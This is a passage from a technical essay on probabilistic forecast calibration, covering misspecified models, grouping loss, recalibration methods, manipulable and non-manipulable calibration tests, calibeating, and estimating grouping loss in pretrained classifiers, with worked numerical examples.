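McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose scoring the average instead. For a candidate distribution Q over θ, Bayes' rule minimizes

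average over Q of [−(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q, prior)/n

and their method, in its log-score version, minimizes

−(1/n) Σ log [average over Q of p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(Q, prior)/n

The last term penalizes departures from the starting distribution and shrinks as n grows. The only other difference is whether the average is taken before or after the logarithm. As n grows, the first expression favors a single best θ, while the second favors the mixture closest to the true distribution. In Gopal's example, that mixture is N(0, 1) over θ, which reproduces N(0, 2) exactly. A learner using the second expression would therefore keep a calibration error of zero in the limit of unlimited training data, although no single θ is right.

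McLatchie and colleagues regard the remaining spread as an advantage. They interpret the weight on θ as the fraction of the data that θ describes best, and a spread that never shrinks as uncertainty due to misspecification. In one of their examples, the slope of a regression is either 2 or −2, chosen at random for each case with equal probability. An equal mixture of the two slopes describes these data, though no single slope does. They prove that predictions become calibrated whenever some mixture of the rules reproduces the truth. If no mixture does, the predictions are generally miscalibrated, even with unlimited data.

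Gopal's zero calibration error can therefore arise in two ways. A fixed distribution over θ may supply exactly the missing variance by coincidence. If the truth were N(0, 3), the same model would be miscalibrated from the start. Or the training method may have fitted the spread of that distribution to make the predictions right. Someone who reports a zero for an ensemble or a Bayesian model should explain where its distribution over parameters came from.

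### A fault that no amount of training exposes

A simpler example does not depend on the learning method. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 for one input and 0.1 for another, and both inputs are equally common. A model ignores the input and always forecasts the same probability, q, which is its only parameter. The event occurs in half of the training cases, so with unlimited training data the model learns q = 0.5. The event also occurs in half of the test cases, so with unlimited test data the calibration error is zero. Yet no value of q gives the correct probability for both inputs.

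Every one of these forecasts is off by 0.4. The expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the true probabilities, and the difference of 0.16 is the grouping loss. Yet the model's epistemic uncertainty is zero, because its distribution over q has collapsed to a point. Gopal's fixed model, by contrast, makes exactly correct forecasts but classes half of their variance as epistemic. In both examples the calibration error is zero, even though the epistemic uncertainty does not match the avoidable error.

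If the model instead gave 0.501 for the first input and 0.499 for the second, its forecasts would be slightly better, but its calibration error would jump from zero to 0.399, because each forecast would now be compared with the frequency for its own input. Gopalan and Hu use a similar example to argue against the average absolute gap as a measure, since a negligible change in the forecasts can move the gap from zero to almost a half.

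They discuss an alternative, the smooth calibration error. It multiplies each case's error (outcome minus forecast) by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the forecast, averages the products, and takes the largest average that any permitted weighting can produce. If the weights could vary freely, the result would be the ordinary calibration error. In the smooth version, the weights of two forecasts can differ by no more than the forecasts themselves do, so the error rises only to 0.0004 in the example. Such a small value is fair, because a tiny adjustment would make the forecasts calibrated. But the jump in the ordinary error is also informative, because it shows that the two inputs have very different frequencies. An evaluator who puts both forecasts in one bin will miss the jump and the difference in frequencies.

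### When minimizing a loss gives calibration

The constant forecast of 0.5 was calibrated because the model learned the best constant. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition. Under a strictly proper loss, such as the Brier or log score, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its outputs would lower its expected loss. A relabeling replaces each stated probability with a new one that depends only on the old one.

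If an event happens in 60% of the cases where a model forecasts 70%, relabeling those forecasts as 60% lowers their expected Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. If it happens in 70% of them, any other label raises the expected score, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The same proof works for every stated probability.

Minimizing a proper loss gives calibration if the hypothesis class includes every model you can make by changing the probabilities a member outputs. Decision trees meet this condition because a tree sorts inputs into groups and gives each group one probability, and changing those probabilities produces another tree of the same shape. The constant model is a tree with a single group. A larger tree is also calibrated if it learns each group's frequency from unlimited data, even if every group mixes very different cases. For such a class, a calibration error of zero shows that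 training has worked, but it is no evidence that the class contains the true model.

Logistic regression does not meet the condition. With a single input x, it can represent only one family of S-shaped curves, and relabeling their outputs usually gives a curve outside that family. Błasiok and colleagues construct an example with two equally common classes. Inputs of the first class are spread evenly from −3 to 1, and those of the second from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The best logistic curve rises smoothly through these steps. Near x = 1 it gives about 81%, although the true probability is 50% just below that point and 100% just above it. Its calibration error is about 0.12, even with unlimited training data.

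The same class contains a perfectly calibrated member, the flat curve at 50%. But its expected log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the miscalibrated curve, so minimizing the loss favors the miscalibrated one. Optimizing log loss therefore doesn't guarantee calibration, contrary to a claim that Błasiok and colleagues point out in the user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The guide says that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimizes log loss.

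Real models can't represent every relabeling or reach an exact minimum, so the paper also proves an approximate version. It considers only gentle relabelings, whose adjustments change no faster than the forecasts do, and measures how much the best of them would lower the expected squared loss. The smooth calibration error is at most the square root of that reduction. For example, if no gentle relabeling could lower the loss by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. The reduction is also at most twice the smooth calibration error.

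This suggests why large neural networks are often well calibrated without any correction. A few extra layers can carry out a gentle relabeling, so a network trained until no easy gains remain should gain little from one. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for training that penalizes complexity, but they call its application to ordinary network training partly speculative. The argument concerns loss on new cases, which can differ from training loss. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were often badly calibrated.

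When a model is trained with a strictly proper loss on unlimited data, a non-zero calibration error is more informative about the hypothesis class than a zero. If the class contained the truth, minimizing the loss would find it, and the model would be calibrated. A non-zero error therefore means that the class lacks the truth or that training stopped short of the minimum. With limited data, the model may also have settled on the wrong rule by chance.

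### Two forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues describe a climatological forecaster who issues N(0, 2) whatever the state of the atmosphere, μ. This forecaster is the continuous counterpart of the model that ignores its input. The forecast and the overall distribution of outcomes are the same as in Gopal's example, so pairs of forecasts and outcomes look identical in the two cases. But here a forecaster who looked at μ could halve the variance of the forecast, while in Gopal's example there is nothing to look at, and N(0, 2) is the best possible forecast for one outcome.

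The second forecaster is an invention of the meteorologist Thomas Hamill. A master forecaster gives each day's task to one of three students, chosen at random with equal probability. All three know μ, but one always centers the forecast half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and the third gets the center right but uses a variance of 1.69 instead of 1:

| Forecast | PIT values below 0.1 | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
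|---|---|---|
| N(μ + 0.5, 1) | 21.7% | 86% |
| N(μ − 0.5, 1) | 3.7% | 86% |
| N(μ, 1.69) | 4.8% | 97% |
| All three together | 10.1% | 89% |

Every forecast is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel. Gneiting and colleagues show that the share of PIT values below any level p differs from p by at most 0.0032. In their simulation of 10,000 occasions, chance alone shifts the share of values below 0.5 by about 0.005, which is enough to hide a difference that small, so the histogram looks flat.

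A stricter calibration test can expose the errors of Hamill's forecaster. An evaluator who groups the forecasts by their stated variance will find that the narrow ones have too few outcomes in their 90% intervals and the wide ones too many. Gneiting and colleagues recommend another check, comparing the average of the forecast distributions with the distribution of outcomes. For Hamill's forecaster, the average distribution has a variance of about 2.40, while the outcomes have a variance of 2.

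The climatological forecaster passes both checks. It always gives the same forecast, and the outcomes have exactly the stated distribution, so no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can find a fault in its calibration. Yet it is less informative than Hamill's forecaster, which has a worse calibration record but does much better on a proper score. The expected log score of Hamill's forecaster is 0.10 worse than the ideal forecaster's, while that of the climatological forecaster is 0.35 worse.

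### What calibration guarantees

There is a strong argument for calibration despite these examples. Gopalan and Hu compare the real world with a simulated one in which the inputs and forecasts are the same, but each outcome is a coin toss with the forecast as its probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, pairs of forecasts and outcomes have the same distribution in both worlds, so nobody who sees only those pairs can tell the worlds apart.

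The same argument applies to decisions. Suppose someone chooses an action from the forecast alone, and the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome. Any such policy then has the same expected payoff in both worlds. In the simulated world the forecasts are the true probabilities, so the best such policy is to treat them as true. That policy is therefore also the best in the real world, where it earns the expected payoff that the forecasts imply. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that forecasts are calibrated if treating them as true is optimal for every decision of this kind.

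In the two-input example, someone who earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one expects to earn 0.5 from a forecast of 0.5, and does earn 0.5 on average. With the true probabilities, they would average 0.9. Knowing the input helps only when it would change the best action, and in the earlier umbrella decision, with its threshold of 10%, it would not. Someone who knows only the 0.5 always carries the umbrella and loses 0.1 on the dry half of the days, an average of 0.05 a day. Someone who knows the true probabilities loses the same amount on average, because carrying the umbrella is clearly best at 0.9 and has the same expected loss as leaving it at 0.1.

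The guarantee weakens gradually as calibration error grows. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from trusting the forecasts, compared with making the best use of them, is at most twice the calibration error, so an error of 0.03 can lead to a loss of at most 0.06. Gopalan and Hu give an example that reaches this limit: the forecast is always 50%, and the true probability is slightly higher. If the true probability is 53%, someone who bets against the event wins 47% of the time instead of 53%. But if the forecasts are spread evenly and each is 0.03 too high, the loss is less than 0.001 for any such decision, because the error changes the best action only for forecasts near a decision threshold.

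Whether the hypothesis class contains the truth therefore doesn't matter to someone who decides about one case at a time and knows only the forecast. That person can safely use Gopal's "incorrect" model, and nobody could do better without further inputs.

### Where the guarantee stops

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argued in a November 2024 blog post that the guarantee can seem to border on a tautology. It concerns the average payoff of decisions and assumes that the decision-maker has only the forecast. In medicine and many other fields, people want a human expert to decide because the expert may have information the model lacks. If the expert could add nothing, the organization could automate the decision.

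Someone else may also have information that the forecaster lacks. Suppose a forecaster always predicts 0.5, as in the two-input example, and accepts any bet at even odds. An opponent who sees the input bets on the event when its probability is 0.9 and against it when its probability is 0.1. The forecaster expects to break even but loses 80% of the stake on average. The forecasts are still calibrated, but the opponent chooses the forecaster's side of each bet using an input that the forecaster cannot see.

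Even an expert with useful information may have trouble combining it with a calibrated forecast. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational expert becomes more willing to act as either the model's confidence or their own rises. It proves that in some cases no policy of this kind is optimal, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the expert's confidence is informative.

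A small example illustrates how this can happen. A model gives each patient a 40% or 60% chance of benefiting from a treatment, and a doctor independently judges the benefit unlikely or likely. The four combinations are equally common, and the table gives the share of patients who would actually benefit:

| Model's forecast | Doctor thinks "unlikely" | Doctor thinks "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 70% |
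| 60% | 80% | 40% |

Each row averages to the model's forecast, so the model is calibrated. The doctor's judgment is informative too, since 45% of the "unlikely" patients would benefit, compared with 55% of the "likely" ones. If the only goal is to make correct decisions, the best policy is to treat the patients with true chances of 70% and 80%, which is right for 75% of patients. But among the patients the doctor considers likely to benefit, this policy treats those with a 40% forecast and not those with a 60% forecast. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat as the forecast rises can be right for at most 70% of patients, which is still better than the 60% achieved by following the model alone.

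The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the conflict disappears if the true frequency never falls as either the model's or the expert's confidence rises, a property they call alignment. Calibrating the model separately at each level of the expert's confidence is enough to achieve alignment. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) provides some experimental evidence that alignment matters. In the study, 703 people played an online card game with help from a model whose alignment the researchers could adjust. Better alignment went with better results, and recalibrating the model's confidence to match the players' own confidence levels improved both alignment and results. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that perfect alignment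 also lets decision-makers learn the best policy more efficiently.

The guarantee also applies only on average, but people often have to justify individual decisions. In Hullman's example, a doctor accused of negligence may need to show that nobody could have made a better decision for that patient with the information available. The doctor cannot show this with a calibrated forecast, because another calibrated model may have given the same patient a very different probability.

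Finally, the guarantee does not help someone decide whether to learn more before acting. In a second post, *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty* (2024), Hullman grants that calibrated forecasts resolve epistemic uncertainty in one sense, because anyone who sees only forecasts and outcomes cannot distinguish them from the true probabilities. But the forecasts leave out how firmly the evidence supports each probability. She concedes that this omission is hard to criticize as long as people judge predictions only by their average loss, but argues that a fuller account still helps people communicate beliefs and find out what went wrong.

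The fair coin and the coin of unknown bias both have a calibrated forecast of 50%. Suppose someone can win a cash prize for guessing the next toss correctly, and can pay to see one toss first. Seeing a toss of the fair coin is worth nothing. With the other coin, guessing that the next toss will match the first is right two-thirds of the time instead of half, so seeing the first toss is worth up to 1/6 of the prize. The buyer can't tell from the forecast alone which coin is worth paying to see.

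## Ask whether the calibration was produced by adjustment or strategy

It matters how a low calibration error came about, because a forecaster can achieve one without knowing anything about individual cases. A model that always forecasts the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is calibrated but doesn't distinguish one case from another. An engineer can also calibrate a finished model by adjusting it, and a forecaster can become calibrated over time by using a strategy to choose each day's forecast.

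### Recalibration on held-out data

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities using cases that the model did not train on. The standard methods use only the forecasts and outcomes of those cases, not the inputs.

Temperature scaling is a common way to recalibrate neural networks. A classifier computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. Before that conversion, temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number, T, chosen to give the best log score on the held-out cases. For a yes-or-no event, T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so a forecast of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81% (about 4.4 to 1). The classes keep their order, so the model makes the same classifications with different confidence.

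Isotonic regression allows any adjustment that never reverses the order of two forecasts. It replaces forecasts with observed frequencies and merges neighboring groups wherever the frequencies fall as the forecasts rise. In the earlier example, where events with a forecast of 0.82 occurred more often than those with a forecast of 0.88, isotonic regression gives both groups 0.85. The calibration error falls from 0.06 to zero, but the model no longer separates two groups whose frequencies differ.

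Foster and Hart give a useful way to keep track of such losses. Forecasting, as Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe it, consists of sorting cases into groups and giving each group a label, which is its forecast. The Brier score then splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = K + R

K is the average squared gap between each group's label and its frequency. R, the refinement score, is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. Changing the labels affects only K, unless it merges groups with different frequencies, which raises R.

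Take again the two inputs with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and suppose that a model is overconfident about both:

| Forecasts for the two inputs | K | R | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 (original) | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 (temperature scaling, T = 2.09) | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 (base rate) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both adjustments remove all the calibration error, but the second also removes everything the model knew about the inputs.

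Recalibration can also reveal knowledge that poor labels had hidden. In an example from Foster and Hart, it rains every other day, and a forecaster says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry one. The forecasts sort wet days from dry ones perfectly, so R is zero, and relabeling them as 100% and 0% makes every forecast correct. The forecaster's knowledge is in the sorting, which calibration error does not measure before or after the adjustment.

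The cases used to fit an adjustment cannot also test it. Isotonic regression has a calibration error of exactly zero on the data it was fitted to, because it sets each group's new forecast to the observed frequency in that group. An evaluator needs a separate set of cases, and should also ask for the results from before recalibration.

### Tuning a wrong model until its intervals are right

A similar adjustment works for forecasts of a quantity. Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, start from problems such as predicting insurance losses, where a simple model may have tails that are too thin. They keep the model and its Bayesian posterior but change the predictive distribution to

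f(y) ∝ ∫ p(y | θ)^η p(θ | data) dθ

The power η is a tuning parameter. Values below 1 widen the forecast. Wu and Martin estimate the coverage by resampling the data and adjust η until the coverage matches its target.

In Gopal's example, unlimited training left the model predicting N(0, 1) when the truth was N(0, 2). Raising a normal density with variance 1 to the power η and rescaling it gives a normal density with variance 1/η. Setting η to 0.5 therefore produces N(0, 2) and returns the calibration error to zero, even though the hypothesis class still contains no distribution with a variance of 2.

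The repair is exact here only because the true distribution has the same shape as the model's. Wu and Martin define calibration at one chosen level, and other levels can stay wrong. If the outcomes follow a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, tuning can make the normal model's 95% upper limit correct, but outcomes will exceed its 99% limit 2.2% of the time instead of 1%.

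### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Other theoretical work concerns forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A forecaster is coherent if her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which protects her from accepting a set of bets that is sure to lose. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster who gets this feedback must expect to be calibrated.

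The forecaster starts with a probability distribution over every possible sequence of weather. Each forecast is the conditional probability of rain, given what she knows at the time. A tester selects days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as "every day with a forecast near 30%". If the rule selects infinitely many days, she must be certain that the share of rainy days among them will approach her average forecast for those days.

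The proof treats each error (outcome minus forecast) as the winnings from a bet. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the expected winnings are zero every day, whatever has happened before, so the average winnings shrink to zero.

The theorem describes her beliefs, and the actual temperatures may not match them. Suppose 80% of temperatures over many years have exceeded the medians she forecast. Under her distribution, this was a very unlikely coincidence, and the next temperature still has an even chance of exceeding its median. If she recalibrates, she abandons the probabilities that her beliefs imply. Dawid found this troubling, because no sensible forecaster is so sure of being calibrated. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that the distribution must already specify her response to every possible history. Nobody could write down such a distribution, but Kadane did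 not find the conclusion unreasonable for someone who had one. Dawid saw no difficulty for a statistical system such as a diagnostic program, since its users never thought it infallible and can modify it when it fails.

His paper also contains a misspecified model that stays calibrated as it learns. A forecaster assumes that each day's weather is an independent toss of one coin, with every bias equally likely at first. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose that each day actually has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. Then it rains on half of all days and the forecasts settle at 50%, so they are calibrated. Neither more training data nor a larger test of overall calibration reveals the mistake, but a tester who looks only at days that follow a rainy day will find rain on 80% of them.

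### A forecaster who knows nothing

A forecaster can expect to be calibrated, but no fixed forecasting rule can guarantee it. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and knows the rule that turns past weather into forecasts. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) gives a probabilistic version, in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it.

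Randomizing gets around this. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather without knowing what produces it. This holds even if the weather is chosen by an adversary who knows the method and all past forecasts. Only the forecaster's randomization is hidden from the adversary, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the setting in *Faster online calibration without randomization*. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper, saying it "cannot be true", and it appeared seven years after the technical report.

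Hart's own proof, which dates from 1995, reverses the order of play:

1. Allow only N evenly spaced forecasts, and let the game last T days.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew nature's strategy, including any randomization. She could then work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest permitted forecast.
3. Rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to her calibration error, and chance would add at most ½√(N/T) on average. If T is at least N³, the total is at most 1/N.
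4. She therefore has a good reply to each of nature's strategies. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game with randomized strategies, some single strategy must then do equally well against all of them.

An expected calibration error of at most 0.1 takes 1,000 days by this argument, and 0.05 takes 8,000.

The proof shows that a method exists without supplying one, but simple methods are known. One, called forecast hedging, keeps a tally for each permitted forecast: the number of rainy days so far minus the number that the forecasts implied. Suppose the tally is +6 for forecasts of 40% and −3 for forecasts of 50%. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the larger tally gets the smaller probability. To see the effect, multiply each tally by its expected change and add the results:

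- Rain: (1/3)(6)(0.6) + (2/3)(−3)(0.5) = 0.2
- No rain: (1/3)(6)(−0.4) + (2/3)(−3)(−0.5) = 0.2

A positive sum means that the tallies tend to drift away from zero. The sum is the same whatever the weather, so no weather can increase the drift, and a finer grid of forecasts makes it smaller. If a forecast's tally is zero, the forecaster can announce that forecast. Otherwise, a suitable neighboring pair always exists, because the tally for 0% is never negative and the tally for 100% is never positive.

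This forecaster uses no meteorology, yet her forecasts are as safe to act on as any calibrated forecasts. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that calibration in this sequential setting is equivalent to having no long-run regret from acting on the forecasts, for all bounded payoffs at once. A forecaster can therefore provide this guarantee without being an expert.

### Stricter tests

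Additional checks, such as testing calibration separately on days after rain, do not necessarily expose a strategic forecaster. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that a forecaster who knows the checks can pass any countable list of them, even a list of every such check that a computer program could carry out. The forecasting method for that list is not computable.

Other tests have the same problem. A test is sound if it rarely rejects someone who states the true probabilities. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the field, describes Alvaro Sandroni's 2003 proof that any sound test that ends after a fixed number of days can be passed on every sequence by a randomized strategy, about as reliably as by a true expert. The minimax argument works again because a forecaster who knew how nature randomized could pass by announcing the true probabilities.

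The result is less surprising if you consider a test that lasts one day. Suppose someone forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Rain and no rain are both quite possible if the forecast is right, so a sound test can hardly reject it.

Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that must reject within a finite time but may take forever to accept. In 2008 Eran Shmaya extended it to tests with no time limit. Both extensions cover tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Choosing the test at random does not help if the forecaster knows the odds, because a mixture of sound tests is also sound. But the forecaster needs to know something about the test, since no single strategy can pass every sound test.

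### Tests that resist manipulation

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, require more of the expert, who must hand over a complete theory in advance, including the forecasts it would give after weather that never occurs. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that does not need that assumption.

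The tester starts with a list of weather sequences that includes at least one continuation of every possible finite history, such as the list of all sequences with finitely many rainy days. Around each listed sequence, the tester draws a neighborhood containing all sequences that share its first t days. The tester makes t large enough that the expert's theory gives the neighborhood, excluding the listed sequence, a tiny probability. These probabilities total at most 1/2, and the tester repeats the construction with limits of 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The theory fails if the actual weather is not on the list but falls inside a neighborhood every time.

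A true theory fails the test with probability zero. But the neighborhoods for different theories surround the same listed sequences, so the theories' rejection sets overlap heavily. No matter how an ignorant expert randomizes among theories, there are sequences on which the chosen theory is certain to fail.

This protection is weak in practice. The sequences that expose an ignorant expert form a large set in a topological sense, but that set can have a very low probability. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, or that a passing theory is close to the truth. For any finite list of possible processes, an ignorant expert can still arrange to pass with probability close to 1 under each. One version of the test rejects in finite time, but this can take extremely long.

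Limits on computing power offer another defense. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, and no efficient conventional algorithm for that is known. Comparing forecasters is more practical. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that two sequences of forecasts that both meet a stricter calibration criterion must agree in the long run. Intuitively, if one forecast exceeds the other by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days, their averages over those days cannot both match the frequency of rain. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein found a test that identifies the informed expert of two within a fixed time, but both may pass if neither is informed.

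### Calibeating

Since anyone can drive the calibration score K to zero, Foster and Hart conclude in their 2022 paper that expertise lies in R, and that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone. Forecast hedging discards a forecaster's expertise, so they ask whether someone can gain calibration and keep the expertise without knowing future outcomes. Their method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the previous days with a forecast of 70%, the next forecast of 70% becomes 40%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's K. They call this "calibeating". With ten possible forecasts, the new Brier score exceeds the original R by at most 10(ln t + 1)/t after t days, or about 0.01 after 10,000 days. The guarantee holds for any weather, even if the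 frequencies keep changing.

Doing this requires no knowledge of the weather, because the original forecaster has already done the sorting. The new forecasts may not be calibrated, but a randomized version of the method achieves both aims.

If the calibration part of the Brier score goes to zero, so does the matching part of every bounded proper score. But a forecaster who calibeats another under the Brier score may fail to do so under a different proper score, because the two scores can rank the forecasters' sorting differently. The 2026 paper shows this with two perfectly calibrated forecasters. The simple replacement method avoids this problem for every proper score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast.

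### Frozen models and held-out data

Machine-learning researchers usually freeze a model before testing it on held-out cases. A frozen model gets no feedback, so it cannot tally outcomes or hedge, and the guarantees against arbitrary outcomes do not apply to it. Those guarantees can apply to a deployed system whose operators update its recalibration after every outcome. Such a system can keep a low calibration error while the underlying model gets steadily worse at telling cases apart.

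Calibration is still easy to achieve without feedback if the held-out cases come from the same population as the earlier data. A forecaster can estimate the base rate from 1,000 earlier cases and forecast it every time. If the event occurs in 30% of the population, the estimate will be off by about 0.012 on average, and that difference is the entire calibration error.

Knowing that the order of the cases carries no information does not remove the problem either. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, study sequences in which every reordering is equally likely, as in a shuffled test set. An ignorant forecaster can still pass any sound test of finite length. For infinite sequences, they construct a test that nobody can manipulate, because the data then determine the underlying frequency exactly. Their forecasters still see each outcome before making the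 next forecast, and they have no inputs that distinguish the cases.

The evaluator of a frozen model has an advantage that these testers lack, because the evaluator can group forecasts by input. The model's forecast for every possible input is already fixed, much like those of the expert who must hand over a complete theory, so the model can't adapt to the groups the evaluator chooses. A base-rate forecast passes the overall test but fails in any group where the event is more or less common than average.

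## Look for errors that cancel among inputs with the same confidence

If a model gives the same forecast to inputs with different true probabilities, its errors can cancel. An evaluator can estimate how much error has canceled, look for the groups of inputs in which the error occurs, or train a second model to predict on which inputs the first will do badly.

### Three parts of a score

In Foster and Hart's split of the Brier score into K and R, the refinement score R mixes randomness in the outcomes with differences in true probability among cases that get the same forecast. Splitting R separates the two. For a forecast s, let c be the frequency of the event among all cases with that forecast, and let p\* be the true probability for a particular input. Then

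Brier score = average of (s − c)² + average of (c − p\*)² + average of p\*(1 − p\*)

The first term, K, is the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, and the third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if every forecast equals the true probability.

The proof starts from the earlier result that the expected score for one input is (s − p\*)² + p\*(1 − p\*). Writing s − p\* as (s − c) + (c − p\*) and squaring it gives (s − c)², (c − p\*)² and a cross term, 2(s − c)(c − p\*). Among cases with the same forecast, s − c is constant and c − p\* averages zero, so the cross term averages zero too. The averages of the two squares are the calibration loss and the grouping loss, which therefore add up to the excess risk that Lahlou and colleagues use to define epistemic uncertainty.

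In *Beyond Calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) illustrate grouping loss with a model of cancer risk. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.6 for every patient, when half have a true risk of 1.0 and half have a true risk of 0.2. Cancer occurs in 60% of the patients, so the calibration loss is zero. Every true risk is 0.4 away from the prediction, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The outcome is certain for the first half and has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the second, so the irreducible loss averages 0.08. The expected Brier score is the sum of the three losses, 0 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24.

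*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves the same split for every proper score. Under the log score, the risk model's expected penalty is 0.673 nats, of which 0.423 is grouping loss and 0.250 is irreducible. Under this score, grouping loss also measures the information about the outcome that the inputs contain and the forecast leaves out.

High accuracy does not rule out grouping loss. Suppose a model forecasts a 70% risk for a set of patients, half with a true risk of 55% and half with 85%. The model is calibrated, and it classifies these patients as accurately as possible because every true risk is above 50%, but every forecast is off by 15 percentage points. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how this could arise in a neural network whose last layer turns one weighted sum of features into a probability. The true probability may also depend on a combination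 of features that does not affect this sum. If the true probability is above the forecast for half the inputs with a given forecast and equally far below it for the other half, the network remains calibrated.

### Estimate the grouping loss

The grouping loss depends on p\*, which nobody observes. But an evaluator can observe the frequency of the event in a region of similar inputs. If two regions have the same forecasts and different frequencies, the model has grouped cases that differ. The estimator of Perez-Lebel and colleagues uses this in five steps:

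1. Sort the cases into bins by forecast, and divide each bin's cases into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a decision tree that uses the inputs to predict the outcomes within each bin. Its branches divide the bin into regions. For a neural network, the tree uses the network's internal representation of each input just before the last layer.
3. On the second half, calculate the frequency of the event in each region and its squared distance from the frequency in the whole bin. Average these squared distances, weighting each region by its number of cases.
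4. Subtract the amount that sampling noise adds to this average.
5. Subtract the variation in frequency that merely follows the different forecasts within the bin.

The separate halves matter because a tree can always find regions that differ by chance in the data used to fit it.

Suppose the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 contains two regions with 100 test cases each, and the event occurs in 75% of one and 55% of the other. Each frequency is 0.1 from the bin's average of 65%, so the third step gives 0.010. Even if the true frequencies were equal, noise would produce an average of about 0.001. The fourth step estimates this amount as

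average of μ(1 − μ)/(m − 1) over the regions, minus c(1 − c)/(n − 1)

where μ and m are a region's frequency and number of cases, and c and n are those of the bin. Here the result is 0.0011. For the fifth step, the evaluator fits a smooth reliability curve and calculates its variance within the bin. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.7 and match the frequencies, that variance is 0.1²/12, or 0.0008. The corrected estimate is about 0.008.

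Binning thus adds apparent grouping loss while hiding calibration loss. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.82 and 0.88, a single bin hides the entire calibration loss of 0.0036 and adds 0.0009 to the apparent grouping loss.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

The variance of the true probabilities at a given forecast is the sum of the variance between the regions' averages and the variance within the regions. The estimator measures only the first. For example, an evaluator might divide the 0.6 risk model's patients into two equal regions, where three-quarters of the patients in one region and one-quarter in the other have a true risk of 1.0. Cancer then occurs in 80% of the first region's patients and 40% of the second's. The estimate is 0.04, although the grouping loss is 0.16. If both regions had the same mix of patients, the estimate would be zero.

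Smaller regions can reveal more of the errors that cancel, but they also contain fewer cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this trade-off in simulations with known true probabilities and a calibrated logistic regression. With small enough regions, the corrected estimate approached the true grouping loss from below, while the version without the last two steps overestimated it substantially. The estimator failed when some regions had fewer than two cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend about 15 bins and about a dozen cases per region.

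The bound holds for the population quantity, but noise can push an estimate above the true grouping loss, or below zero, as it did for some of the networks they tested.

### Results on pretrained models

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, where the event was that the top label was correct. They tested the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images showing the same kinds of object in the form of paintings, toys, tattoos or origami. They also tested BART, a language model, after training it to judge whether a question from the website Yahoo Answers belonged to a stated topic. The training covered five of the ten topics.

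The last two columns of the table give estimated lower bounds. Recalibration here means isotonic regression on held-out cases.

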